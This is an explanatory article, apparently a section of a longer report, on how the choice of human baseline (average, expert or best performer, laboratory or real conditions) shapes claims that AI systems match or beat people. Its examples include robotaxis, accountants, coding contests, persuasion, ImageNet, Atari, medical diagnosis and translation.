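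Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan found the same effect in three studies with 4,566 participants, published in 2021 as *How safe is safe enough?* People demanded very high levels of safety before they would use an automated car because they believed they drove better than average and generally distrusted algorithms. Tech Brew (2026) also reports evidence that people hold automated cars to a higher standard than human drivers.

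In a 2019 survey of 499 people, Liu, Yang and Xu measured how safe automated cars must be for people to accept them. They presented different levels of traffic risk, from either automated or human-driven cars, and asked whether each was acceptable. To be equally tolerable, automated cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones, or 75% to 80% less risky. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would meet that standard, but the 68% reduction that IIHS found for police-reportable crashes would not. The risks in the survey were hypothetical, so the answers may not predict whether people will ride in a robotaxi.

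Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than today's. At that level, Waymo would have had about 10 injury crashes in its 271 million miles, but it had 183. Of these, 88 were rear-end collisions, in which the Waymo is usually the vehicle in front. Better driving by Waymo's cars can prevent only some of those collisions while people are driving the cars behind.

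## Average, expert or best performer

Most adults in rich countries drive, so the average driver can at least do the task. But much of the work AI systems now do is beyond the average adult. The average adult cannot prepare a company's monthly accounts, for example, so outperforming them at this task would prove little. In office work, research and games, a comparison depends heavily on which people set the baseline and whether it uses their typical result or their best one.

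Researchers draw on roughly five kinds of people: the general population, adults with some training in the task, junior professionals, experts, and champions or record holders. They can then use the group's mean, median, some percentile or best attempt. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 15 in each group, and an AI system scores 70:

| Group | Mean | Share of the group below 70 | Expected best of ten people |
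|---|---|---|---|
| General population | 30 | 99.6% | 53 |
| Trained adults | 45 | 95% | 68 |
| Junior professionals | 50 | 91% | 73 |
| Experts | 60 | 75% | 83 |

The system is ten points ahead of the average expert, but it would probably lose to the best of ten junior professionals. "Better than experts" can therefore be a weaker claim than "better than junior staff" if the first refers to the average expert and the second to the best of a junior group. The table has no row for record holders because a record is already a best result, usually from an unknown number of attempts.

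The mean and median are equal in a normal distribution, but not when a few people do far better than the rest. If five people score 10, 10, 20, 30 and 90, the median is 20 and the mean is 32. A system that scores 25 is above the median but below the mean.

### Why the best score rises with the number of people

Testing more people leaves the expected average where it was but raises the expected best. With two people, the better score equals their average plus half the gap between them. For two draws from a normal distribution, half the gap averages the standard deviation divided by √π. If experts average 60 with a standard deviation of 15, then

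expected best of two = 60 + 15 ÷ √π ≈ 68

Larger groups give these results, with an AI system that scores 75 for comparison:

| Experts tested | Expected best | AI system, at 75 | Chance that it beats them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 15 ahead | 84% |
| 2 | 68 | 7 ahead | 71% |
| 5 | 77 | 2 behind | 42% |
| 10 | 83 | 8 behind | 18% |
| 100 | 98 | 23 behind | Almost none |

The experts are no better in the last row than in the first. The AI system hasn't changed either, yet it goes from clearly ahead to far behind. A paper that reports the best human score without the number of people tested has left out something the reader needs. (The normal curve also stops being realistic near the top of a test. For 1,000 experts it predicts a best score of 109 out of 100.)

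The best score in a group is partly luck. If all ten experts were equally skilled and their scores differed only by chance, the expected best score would still be 83, but the person who got it would average 60 on further tests. Separating skill from luck requires testing each person several times, which is expensive, so most studies test each person only once.

Developers can run an AI model many times on the same task, and counting only the best result raises its score, as it does with a group of people. Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Accounting*, ran nine models eight times on each of 160 accounting tasks. The best model by one measure completed 21.5% of the tasks at least once in eight tries, but no model completed more than 2.6% of them on all eight. Comparing a model's best of eight attempts with one attempt by a person would favor the model, and the bias is reversed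 when the model's average is compared with the best of several people.

### The best of about three experts

*TasteVal* makes the second kind of comparison. Its 24 experts had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA. There were eight tasks, so about three experts per task if each did one, and the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. People and models could each use one high-end graphics chip for up to 40 hours of experiments. The main measure is

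compute multiplier = expert's computing time ÷ model's computing time to reach the same score

Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it typically needed about 17 hours to match what the best expert achieved in 40. This is a demanding standard for the model, because the benchmark compares its average over six runs on each task with the best human attempt.

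The interval accounts for the choice of tasks and variation between the model's runs, but not for which experts happened to take part. If one more expert per task had reached the same scores in 20% less time, the multiplier would have been about 1.8, with an interval from 0.9 to 3.5. Opus 5.5 would still probably be ahead, but a tie would be possible. An earlier model, Opus 4.8, had a multiplier of 0.84, slightly behind the best expert attempts. It would have compared better with the average of the same experts, and might have been ahead.

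### Twelve accountants

In October 2026, the company Mercor published a test of 12 accountants whom it calls junior, though all were licensed and had about five and a half years of experience on average. They worked through four month-end scenarios without AI, each of which required them to find the right numbers in a company's files, do the calculations and fill in a table of results. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports that they scored about 37% on average, with scores from 0% to about 90%. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts.

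Opus 5 beat even the best human attempt, so the choice of summary statistic doesn't change the result. The small sample doesn't explain the 63-point gap. If the accountants' scores had a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of their mean would be about 9 points.

The choice of baseline affects when AI overtook accountants. OpenAI's o3 passed their average in spring 2025. GPT-5 later reached about 69%, well above the average but below the best human attempt. Only more recent models have beaten every accountant in the study. The claim "AI now outperforms junior accountants" could have appeared more than a year earlier if the baseline had been the average.

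Nobody measured more senior accountants on the same tasks. The people who wrote the tasks expected a junior accountant to score 30% and a mid-level one 55%, but those are guesses. The scoring may also make the accountants look worse than they are. Mercor originally designed the tasks to defeat AI models, with hard-to-spot requirements that built on one another, so one overlooked number could ruin a score. Barton acknowledges that the tasks happened to test what AI does best, such as close attention to instructions, and left out much of the job, such as dealing with clients.

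Mercor also sells expert labor and training data to AI developers, so it isn't a neutral party. But its own benchmark, APEX-Accounting, is less flattering to AI. The 12 accountants did simplified versions of the benchmark's tasks. On the full versions, Opus 5 scores 54.5%, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. The top score on a later, 100-task version is 71.5%, but Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* still warns that AI agents cannot reliably close a company's books.

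Each task in the full benchmark has a model answer that scores 100%, and AI scores about half that. The 42 accountants who built the benchmark had a median of 11 years' experience, but the model answers were written by people who knew where the traps were, so the 100% doesn't show how well an expert would do on the tasks. About 14 experts worked on each fictional company, and Barton says that some benchmark tasks now take many experts tens of hours to build, and that one person therefore could not complete them without similar time and help. Individual accountants scored 37% on easier tasks. No individual has shown they can score 100% on the harder ones, and it is still unknown how a single experienced accountant would do on the full tasks.

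### A high rank from a few high scores

Programming contests offer a much larger human sample. AtCoder, a Japanese company, runs contests in which people write programs for problems with no known perfect solution, such as planning delivery routes. A contest typically attracts about 1,000 people and lasts either about four hours or one to two weeks. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) gave AI models 40 past problems and ranked their results against those of the human contestants.

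AtCoder converts an entrant's rank in each contest into a number called performance, which usually falls between 0 and 3,500. An entrant's average performance is the mean of these numbers, but AtCoder's own leaderboard uses a rating that gives more weight to the entrant's best results. The company does this to encourage people to try risky ideas and enter contests they might do badly in. Someone who alternates between 2,400 and 600 has the same average performance as someone who gets 1,500 every time, but a higher rating.

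OpenAI's o4-mini-high, given four hours to improve each program, ranked in the top 11.8% of contestants by rating but only the top 22.3% by average performance. Imajuku and colleagues compared it with people who had similar ratings. It reached a performance of 2,400 on 5.0% of the problems, slightly more often than those people (4.0%), but it reached 1,600 on only 32.5%, compared with 56.2% for them. Its best results resembled a strong contestant's, but its ordinary results were closer to those of people rated 1,600 to 1,700, about 450 points below its own rating.

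With less opportunity to revise, the choice of statistic reversed the verdict on another model:

| | OpenAI's o3-high | Average contestant |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | 1,456 | 1,414 |
| Average performance | 1,044 | 1,260 |

Imajuku and colleagues recommend average performance for judging AI, because a single exceptional result can inflate a rating.

Models don't always rank higher by rating than by average performance. o4-mini-high was in the top 31.2% by average performance but only the top 48.2% by rating on a subset of ten problems that included none of its best results. These models are now well behind the leading ones, but the same problem could arise with any system that is very good at some tasks and mediocre at others.

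The "average contestant" is also an average only among people who had entered at least five of these contests, so even the lowest-ranked model might write better optimization programs than nearly everyone in the general population.

### From random volunteers to world champions

The most thorough comparison of human groups comes from a study of persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with either a person or an AI model, and rate it again. The people they were trying to persuade did not know which they were talking to. The table shows how far each group moved opinion, in percentage points, compared with a chat about something unrelated:

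| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions, and the researchers offered prizes of up to £1,000. The strongest human group's result was roughly double the weakest group's. AI still beat the strongest group, but its lead was about half as large. A study with only the random workers would also have found AI ahead, but it would have greatly overstated the margin.

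Choosing people by their results on the task worked about as well as choosing them by profession. The tournament began with 1,154 ordinary online workers, and the best of them did slightly better than canvassers who had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers. The difference is too small to show that the workers were better. Canvassers normally work in person, though, so their expertise may not transfer fully to a test in a different medium.

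Group averages could conceal a few people who were more persuasive than AI, so the researchers also estimated each person's effect. The highest of the 318 raw estimates would partly reflect luck, so they used a method that pulls each estimate towards the group's average, especially when there is little data on that person. The highest adjusted estimate was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, compared with 13.9 for AI. In a check without the adjustment, three estimates were significantly above AI's at the 5% level, but about 16 of 318 would be by chance even if everyone were exactly as persuasive as AI.

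A separate experiment compared AI with canvassers whose firm had years of experience raising money for Save the Children. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p, and AI raised it by 21p.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' message length and typing speed, it tied with the coached debaters. The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen to 1.9 points, and the human effect was too small to detect.

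*This House Debates AI* describes 100 debates between 20 experienced human debaters and an older model, Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024. Independent raters judged the model the winner 51.2% of the time, so it was about level with a typical opponent, but five of the debaters had higher average scores. The contest was much closer than in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, where newer models beat every group on that study's measure.

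### ImageNet and Atari

Two of the best-known "human level" claims of the 2010s relied on much weaker human baselines. ImageNet is a collection of photographs that programs sort into 1,000 categories, and a program gets a photo right if the correct category is among its five guesses. In 2015, researchers at Microsoft reported an error rate of 4.94% and compared it with a human rate of 5.1%.

The human figure came from a paper by Russakovsky and colleagues on the ImageNet competition, and it was one person's error rate. Andrej Karpathy, then a graduate student, practiced on 500 photos before labeling 1,500. A second person practiced on 100, labeled 258 and got 12.0% of them wrong. The paper also estimated the error rate of an "optimistic" human by counting a photo as correct if either person got it right. On the 204 photos that both labeled, that rate was 2.4%.

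Those two people therefore supply three human baselines. Machines had narrowly beaten the second person's score by 2013, when the company Clarifai won the ImageNet competition with an error rate of 11.7%. They beat Karpathy's score in 2015, but by only 0.16 percentage points, much less than the margin of error of about 1.1 points either way on 1,500 photos. The third baseline takes the better of the two people's answers on each photo, and Microsoft's program still made about twice as many errors as that baseline.

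For *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar and colleagues trained five people to label photos and corrected for photos that could reasonably have more than one label. Only the newest models matched the best of the five, and people were still more accurate on categories of inanimate objects. On that evidence, models matched a well-trained person about five years after the 2015 announcement.

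The Atari baseline was also one person per game. In 2015, Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, about a program that learned to play 49 old video games. They compared it with a professional games tester who had practiced each game for about two hours. To put different games on one scale, they calculated

normalized score = (program − random play) ÷ (human − random play)

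"Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning" (2015) scored a game-playing program on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the score of a professional games tester. It counted 75% or more as human level, which the program reached on 29 Atari games. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, random play scored 1.7, the tester 31.8 and the program 401.2. The program's normalized score was therefore 1,327%, or about 13 times the human level. But expert players have achieved the best possible score in Breakout, which is 864. If that score replaces the tester's, the program's normalized score falls to 46%.

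The tester remained the standard for years. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 became the first program to beat the standard human score on every game in an enlarged set of 57. By then other researchers had started to object to this baseline. Toromanoff and colleagues' 2019 paper, *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, proposed using world records instead and found that the leading programs scored far below them. By 2023 one program's mean normalized score was about 100 times the human level because very high scores on a few games pulled the mean up, but it had beaten the world record in only 24 of the 57 games.

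World records have the opposite weakness. Each is the best of a very large number of attempts by many players, in some cases over decades, so a program can fall well short of the record and still beat nearly every serious player. Neither baseline shows how the programs compared with an ordinary player who had practiced for a few months.

### Two proposals for a standard population

Researchers can avoid using whoever is available by agreeing on a reference population in advance. Burnell and colleagues limit their representative sample to adults with at least an upper secondary education (the equivalent of finishing high school in the United States) because they want to test abilities that normally develop by adulthood and with formal education. People and AI systems would take the same tests under the same conditions.

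Burnell and colleagues propose a scheme in which a system that scores below the sample's median on any of the ten mental faculties would have a significant weakness. A system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many real situations, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample. They avoid using the highest human score as the main test because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate, which is an instance of the best-of-n problem.

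Well under half of people would be above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be, since each faculty halves the number who qualify. The share would be larger than that because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A system could therefore fall short of this standard while having fewer weaknesses than most people in the sample. The proposal also leaves out everyone without an upper secondary education, so it doesn't measure where a system stands among all adults.

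Romero and colleagues use the whole world's population. They give each test question a level of difficulty:

level = −log<sub>B</sub>(share of the world's people who would answer correctly)

Success becomes B times rarer with each level. If B is 10, a question that one person in ten could answer is at level 1, one that one in a hundred could answer is at level 2, and one that one in a thousand could answer is at level 3. When fitting the scale to data, the researchers add half a level throughout, which doesn't change the steps between levels. A system's level on an ability would then show how rare its performance is among people, whichever benchmark it took.

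The scale starts from written rubrics, which a language model uses to rate how much each question demands of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge. Romero and colleagues check these ratings against the estimated share of people who would succeed, and fit a separate B for each ability. The differences are large:

| Ability | Fitted B | People who would succeed at level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (how long the task is) | 32 | 1 in 33,000 |
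| Attention | 17 | 1 in 4,900 |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) | 6.7 | 1 in 300 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 1 in 130 |

Without this correction, a system at level 3 on both volume and knowledge would seem equally exceptional on each. The method fails for some abilities. For comprehension, B is about 1, which means people found the questions rated as harder barely more difficult than the others. For social understanding, the questions rated as harder appeared to be easier, probably because there were too few of them.

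Nobody has given these tests to a representative sample of humanity. The human results come from sources such as PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, and UK Biobank, a large British health study. Romero and colleagues therefore use a language model to estimate what share of the world's population would answer a question correctly. They give the model the question, the share of test-takers who got it right, and descriptions of both the test-takers and the world's population. They instruct it to allow for age, schooling, forgetting, health and language.

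They tested this step by giving language models one subgroup's results, such as those of younger participants, and asking for the success rate of everyone who took the test. On a set of reasoning puzzles, the models' estimates were off by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 when the subgroup's own rate was used as the estimate. On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, the errors were 12 to 16 points. The models' estimates correlated less closely with the true rates (about 0.5 to 0.7) than the unadjusted subgroup results did (about 0.83).

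Estimating the world's success rate is also harder than either check. In both checks, the model had to predict the result of a larger group that included the subgroup, and everyone in that group had taken the test. The world's population includes hundreds of millions of people unlike anyone in the data. Language models learn disproportionately from Western and English-language text, and Romero and colleagues acknowledge that the errors grow with cultural distance. The estimates are therefore probably least reliable for the people existing baselines already leave out.

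Using AI to estimate the human baseline for AI is also odd. Romero and colleagues reply that the method isn't circular, just as people can define a unit of length from the average human foot and then use it to measure feet. The analogy would be convincing if the baseline came from testing a fair sample of the world's population, but a language model estimated it from the results of schoolchildren and British volunteers. Testing a few thousand people in countries missing from the data would show how good the estimates are, at least for easier questions. The hardest questions would need a larger test, since checking that one person in 10,000 can answer a question means putting it to tens of thousands of people.

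## Laboratory tests and real working conditions

Even a representative sample of people gives a baseline only for the conditions of the test. In a laboratory, people usually know that something is about to happen, which makes them quicker and more alert than they would be at work. They may also care less, because nobody gets hurt if they are wrong. Events that are rare at work come up often in the test, because researchers need enough of them to measure performance. Participants may lack their usual notes, tools and colleagues, work to a time limit, or use unfamiliar equipment. Some of these changes raise the human score and others lower it, so no single adjustment can correct for them all.

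### Drivers who know what is coming

The best-known figures for how quickly people brake come from a review Marc Green published in 2000. Green estimated that a driver who knows when and where a signal will appear takes about 0.70 to 0.75 seconds to notice it and move a foot to the brake. The estimate rises to about 1.25 seconds for a common but unexpected signal, such as the brake lights of the car ahead, and to about 1.5 seconds for a surprise, such as something suddenly moving into the car's path. At 20 m/s, the alerted driver travels about 14 m before braking and the surprised driver travels 30 m. The first driver model in UN Regulation 157 has a delay of 1.15 seconds, which is longer than Green's estimate for an alerted driver and slightly shorter than the estimate for unexpected brake lights.

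Researchers have tried to correct for the warning. Johansson and Rumar, in *Drivers' brake reaction times*, timed a large group of drivers who were expecting a signal. They then timed a small group both with and without warning, and used the ratio to adjust the large group's results:

surprised time = alerted time × (small group's surprised time ÷ small group's alerted time)

Multiplying the large group's median of 0.66 seconds by the ratio of 1.35 gives about 0.9 seconds. That is a much smaller effect than Green's, where surprise doubles the time.

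Heikki Summala objected in the same year that Green's figures take little account of how urgent the situation is. Summala noted that drivers with no warning braked after 1.0 to 1.3 seconds on average when an obstacle was about four seconds away. *Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations* also reports a mean of about 1.1 seconds for an unexpected object.

Some reaction times reported for "unexpected" obstacles are less reliable than they seem. Visual Expert, a website about human factors in crashes, describes a well-known experiment with a median reaction time of 1.1 seconds. Afterwards, the drivers had to return to the scene and point out where they had first seen the obstacle. The researcher measured the distance from there to where they had released the accelerator, then divided it by their speed to get the reaction time. By then the drivers knew what to look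 for, so they may have pointed to a place where they could have seen the obstacle rather than the place where they first saw it.

Data from real emergencies support Summala's objection. In *A farewell to brake reaction times?*, Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016) studied recordings of 116 crashes and 241 near-crashes in which a vehicle closed on the one ahead. They measured urgency as one divided by the time-to-collision, which they estimated from looming, the growth of the lead vehicle's image in the driver's view. Drivers tended to brake when this measure reached about 0.2 per second, meaning a collision was about five seconds away.

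In 142 of the events, the driver looked back at the road after the urgency had already passed 0.2 per second. All but one of these drivers braked within a second, and their average was 0.42 seconds. They were faster than Green's alerted drivers despite having no warning, probably because the danger was extreme and timing started when they saw it. In another 122 events, the driver was watching the road as the urgency rose. Two-thirds of these drivers braked within a second of it reaching 0.2 per second, while 20 braked earlier and 22 took longer.

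These recordings are also biased, because they include only crashes and near-crashes and leave out drivers who saw the problem early and slowed gently. Even so, they support Waymo's decision not to give its modelled driver a fixed response time, since a driver who looks up to find a truck filling the windshield would respond in much less than 1.5 seconds.

### The limit of collision avoidance in a simulator

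Researchers at the German Aerospace Center used a driving simulator to measure how close a call a person could survive, which recordings can't show because nobody can repeat them with less time to spare. The 52 volunteers roughly matched German drivers in age, sex and annual mileage. They drove at 130 km/h past a line of cars and trucks doing 80 km/h, and in every trial one of the cars abruptly moved into their lane. Each volunteer faced 60 of these cut-ins, ten at each of six times-to-collision ranging from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, measured when the car was halfway between the lanes.

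The researchers borrowed their method from experiments on hearing, in which people listen to tones of different volumes and the threshold is the volume they detect half the time. Here the "limit" is the time-to-collision at which half the encounters end in a crash. They found it by fitting a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and can be written as

chance of a collision = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>b × (time-to-collision − limit)</sup>)

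where b sets how steeply the risk falls as drivers get more time. When the time-to-collision equals the limit, the exponent is zero and the chance is 50%.

The limit was 0.72 seconds for the best tenth of the drivers and 1.09 seconds for the worst tenth. At a closing speed of 50 km/h, those times are gaps of about 10 m and 15 m. Collisions were rare at 1.3 seconds and above. Engineers could put an automated car through the same cut-ins and compare its limit, or its whole curve, with the human one.

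Few drivers on a real road would do as well as the volunteers, who knew that a car would cut in and saw it happen about once a minute. They braked on average 0.27 seconds after the other car touched the lane marking, although it had been moving sideways for about half a second by then. They also had fewer collisions as the experiment went on. The researchers accept that they measured what people can do under the best circumstances, but see this as an advantage because it sets a higher standard for automated cars.

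Whether drivers are warned could easily decide a comparison. Suppose alerted drivers have a limit of 0.9 seconds, and drivers who aren't expecting a cut-in take half a second longer to respond. The time-to-collision shrinks by that extra half second before they brake, so their limit is about 1.4 seconds. An automated car with a limit of 1.1 seconds would be worse than the alerted drivers and better than the surprised ones.

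Other conditions put the volunteers at a disadvantage. They had instructions to stay in the left lane and hold 130 km/h until something critical happened, so they could not slow down beside a line of trucks as a careful driver might. The simulator did not move, so they could not feel the car braking. They also had less reason to be careful, because a crash only made the screen go black.

The limit also describes a situation that drivers seldom meet. In the naturalistic driving data that the researchers examined beforehand, very few cut-ins had a time-to-collision under two seconds, and none of those ended in a crash. A system could match the human limit at 0.9 seconds and still be worse than people at handling ordinary lane changes, which are far more common. Drivers at the limit also crash half the time, so matching it would not make a car safe.

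### Mammograms in the clinic and the laboratory

Radiology allows a more direct test of laboratory conditions, because the same person can read the same images in the laboratory and in the clinic. In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) asked nine experienced radiologists to reread screening mammograms they had first read in the clinic, mixed with a second set that none of them had read before. Both sets were "enriched", meaning they contained a larger share of the important cases than is usual in a clinic. The researchers then compared the laboratory decisions about which women to recall for further tests with the original ones.

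On average, the radiologists did better in the clinic than in the laboratory (P = .035), and their results varied less from one radiologist to another (P < .01). A laboratory baseline could therefore understate how well the average radiologist performs and exaggerate how far the best are ahead of the rest.

In *Screening Mammography* (Soh, Lee and colleagues, 2013), ten experts in Australia each reread 200 examinations from their own past work, some in their usual clinic and some in a laboratory set up to resemble it. Their overall accuracy tended to be higher in the tests than in real practice, apparently because they caught more cancers. The increase in cancers caught was not statistically significant, but it appeared in every comparison.

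Missing tools may explain the disagreement. Soh and colleagues point out that readers in the 2008 study sometimes had help from a computer in the clinic but not in the laboratory. In their own study, they kept the information the same in both places, except when they removed the patient's earlier mammograms. Without those, readers agreed less closely with their original decisions.

The choice of cases could also have produced the rise. Soh and colleagues aimed for 20 cancers per set, ten that the reader had caught in the clinic and ten that the reader had missed. In practice, readers miss far fewer than half of cancers. With so many missed cancers in the set, readers had plenty of chances to improve on a second reading, even if the laboratory had no effect on them.

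Then there is the rarity of the disease. Screening finds about seven cancers per 1,000 women, or 0.7%, while cancers made up about 10% of the Australian test sets. Suppose a reader catches 80% of cancers and wrongly recalls 10% of healthy women:

| | Clinic, 1,000 women | Test set, 200 women |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers | 7 | 20 |
| Cancers caught | 5.6 | 16 |
| Healthy women recalled | 99 | 18 |
| Share of recalls that are cancer | 5% | 47% |

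The reader is equally accurate in both columns, but in the clinic about 19 of every 20 recalls are false alarms. Under Australian guidelines, readers should also recall no more than 10% of women at a first screening and 5% at later ones. A reader who knows this may decide not to recall a woman over a doubtful image that the same reader would flag in a test. An AI system with a fixed cutoff makes the same decision about an image in either setting, so its performance relative to the reader could differ between the laboratory and the clinic only because the reader's decisions change.

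### Diagnosis without search or colleagues

The most widely reported comparison of AI with doctors removed much of what doctors normally use. In 2025, Nori and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a step-by-step exercise. The doctor or AI system read a short description, asked questions, ordered priced tests, and gave a diagnosis. Microsoft's "diagnostic orchestrator" got at least 80% right. Twenty-one physicians from the United States and the United Kingdom, who worked on 56 of the cases, averaged 20%. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that the system also cost 19.1% less per case.

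The physicians were generalists, and they could not use search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI. Microsoft said it wanted a fair comparison with raw human performance. Banning search also prevented doctors from looking up the answers, since the journal had published the cases. But the orchestrator had a language model play a panel of doctors with different roles, so the system had a form of consultation that the physicians did not have. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, also point out that the cases are extreme and that Microsoft tested its own system.

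An earlier study suggests how much the ban on search matters. McDuff and colleagues at Google gave 20 internal medicine physicians 302 cases from the same journal and asked for up to ten possible diagnoses for each. The physicians listed the right diagnosis about 35% of the time unaided and 44% of the time when they could search. Google's model, working alone, listed it 59% of the time, so search cut the model's lead from about 24 points to 15. A similar gain in Microsoft's study would have raised the physicians' score from 20% to about 30%, still far below the AI system's 80%. Specialists who could consult each other might have done much better, but Microsoft did not test any.

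Most comparisons since then have had unusual conditions of some kind. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists eight of them. Here are five of its results:

| Task | Doctors | AI | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning on six written cases | 74% | 92% | Tidy summaries in place of raw notes |
| Diagnosis after a text chat with an actor | 66% | 78% | Doctors not used to text chat |
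| Treatment plan after a text chat with an actor | 72% | 95% | The same, with no patient chart to review |
| Diagnosis from emergency department records | 78% | 88% | Patient's answers generated from the discharge summary |
| Second opinion on 76 real emergency cases | 55% | 67% | Text only, no images |

AI did better than the doctors in all of these tests. Text chat probably put the doctors at a disadvantage, because they can normally see, hear and examine their patients. Tidy summaries could help either the AI or the doctors, but they remove the work of deciding which facts in a messy record matter.

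The study of emergency second opinions also tested management decisions on written cases, where AI scored 89% and doctors 34%. AI's lead was 55 points on these cases, compared with 12 on the real ones. The tasks and scoring differed, so realism may not explain the smaller gap, but the written cases alone would have suggested a much larger advantage for AI.

### The argument over doctors and AI

In August 2026, the medical journal *JAMA* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. Drawing on this research, it argues that AI already "rivals or outperforms" doctors at five tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. It predicts that AI working alone will become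 better than doctors who use AI, because doctors will sometimes overrule the AI when it is right.

The evidence on whether adding a person to an AI improves the results is mixed. The essay cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which adding a person to a better-performing AI tended to make the results worse. Margondai and colleagues caution that most of those experiments used simple systems older than today's language models. The *Nature Medicine* list has examples of both outcomes. In the trial with six written cases, doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In a similar trial of management decisions, doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0% and GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%.

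The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, had prepared a new framework that keeps physicians at the center of care. Its chief executive, John Whyte, rejected the essay's conclusion, telling Axios that practicing medicine involves more than carrying out a test (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). On LinkedIn, he accepted that Emanuel might be right about the tasks but replied that "medicine is not a collection of tasks", according to The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*.

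This objection concerns the task, one of the five parts of a baseline. Whyte also objected to the conditions. *American Medical Association Fires Back Against Paper* (Landymore, 2026) reports Whyte's complaint that some of the studies were simulations and not blinded experiments. Some were simulations, but a simulation can also be blinded. The *Nature Medicine* list describes the first text-chat study in the table as randomized and double-blind. Its weakness is that the patients were actors, which blinding doesn't fix. Actors working from a script may be much easier to question than real patients. Whyte also cited a study in *Nature* in which most patients struggled to get the expertise they needed from a chatbot.

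Emanuel doesn't dispute that the evidence comes mostly from simulations. In an interview with Southwick (*Ezekiel Emanuel*, 2026), he attributes this to a lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment, without which hospitals can't easily test AI on its own with real patients. Southwick also reports the cardiologist Eric Topol's conclusion that AI's superiority in real medicine "remains unproven". These positions are closer than the headlines suggested, and differ mainly on how far simulated results are likely to carry over. Two of the essay's authors have a financial stake in the answer. Vinod Khosla is an investor in OpenAI, and Neal Khosla runs a virtual care company.

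Emanuel also pointed out that nobody knows how often doctors misdiagnose patients in ordinary practice. Without that figure, even a complete record of AI's mistakes in real clinics could not be compared with a human baseline.

Results from real clinics are mixed. Medical Economics describes a 2023 randomized trial in which people with type 2 diabetes used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin. They reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, against more than 56 under standard care. The trial was small and tested a narrow task with a clear target. In Kenya, AI support for primary care clinicians improved their written diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures, according to *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. The Kenyan trial tested clinicians with AI, so it can't refute a claim about AI alone, but it does show that better scores on parts of a doctor's job don't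 necessarily mean healthier patients.

### Translation judged by the sentence

In translation, the judges' conditions mattered most. In March 2018, Microsoft announced that its system had reached human parity in translating news from Chinese to English. Hassan and colleagues had asked bilingual crowd workers to score translations one sentence at a time, without the rest of the article. The system's scores did not differ significantly from those of professional translators.

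Later that year, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk repeated the comparison with professional translators as judges. Some judges saw isolated sentences and others saw whole documents:

| | Preferred the human | Preferred the machine | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, sentences | 41% | 50% | 9% |
| Accuracy, documents | 52% | 37% | 11% |
| Fluency, sentences | 51% | 32% | 17% |
| Fluency, documents | 50% | 22% | 29% |

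The professionals rated the human translations clearly more accurate when they judged whole documents, but when they judged single sentences, the machine had a small lead that could have been chance. A sentence can be a reasonable translation by itself and still clash with the one before it, for example by giving the same app a different name. Only a judge who sees both sentences can penalize that. The professionals found the human translations more fluent even when they judged one sentence at a time, so the choice of judges probably mattered as well as the context.

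Toral and colleagues also found that about half of the "Chinese" articles in the original test had been written in English and then translated into Chinese. Translated text tends to be simpler, which made the articles easier for the machine to translate.

In 2021, Freitag and colleagues at Google had professional translators mark every error in a set of human and machine translations from 2020. The human translations scored clearly better, although crowd workers had rated several of the machine systems as highly as the human translators.

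Those systems are now obsolete. Language models can take in a whole article before translating it, which removes the main weakness the document test exposed. The organizers of WMT, the field's main annual competition, subtitled their 2025 report *Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets*. The best systems are now about as good as professional translators at news and everyday writing in widely used languages. They are less reliable in literature and in languages with little text online.

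### Contractors and the people who maintain the code

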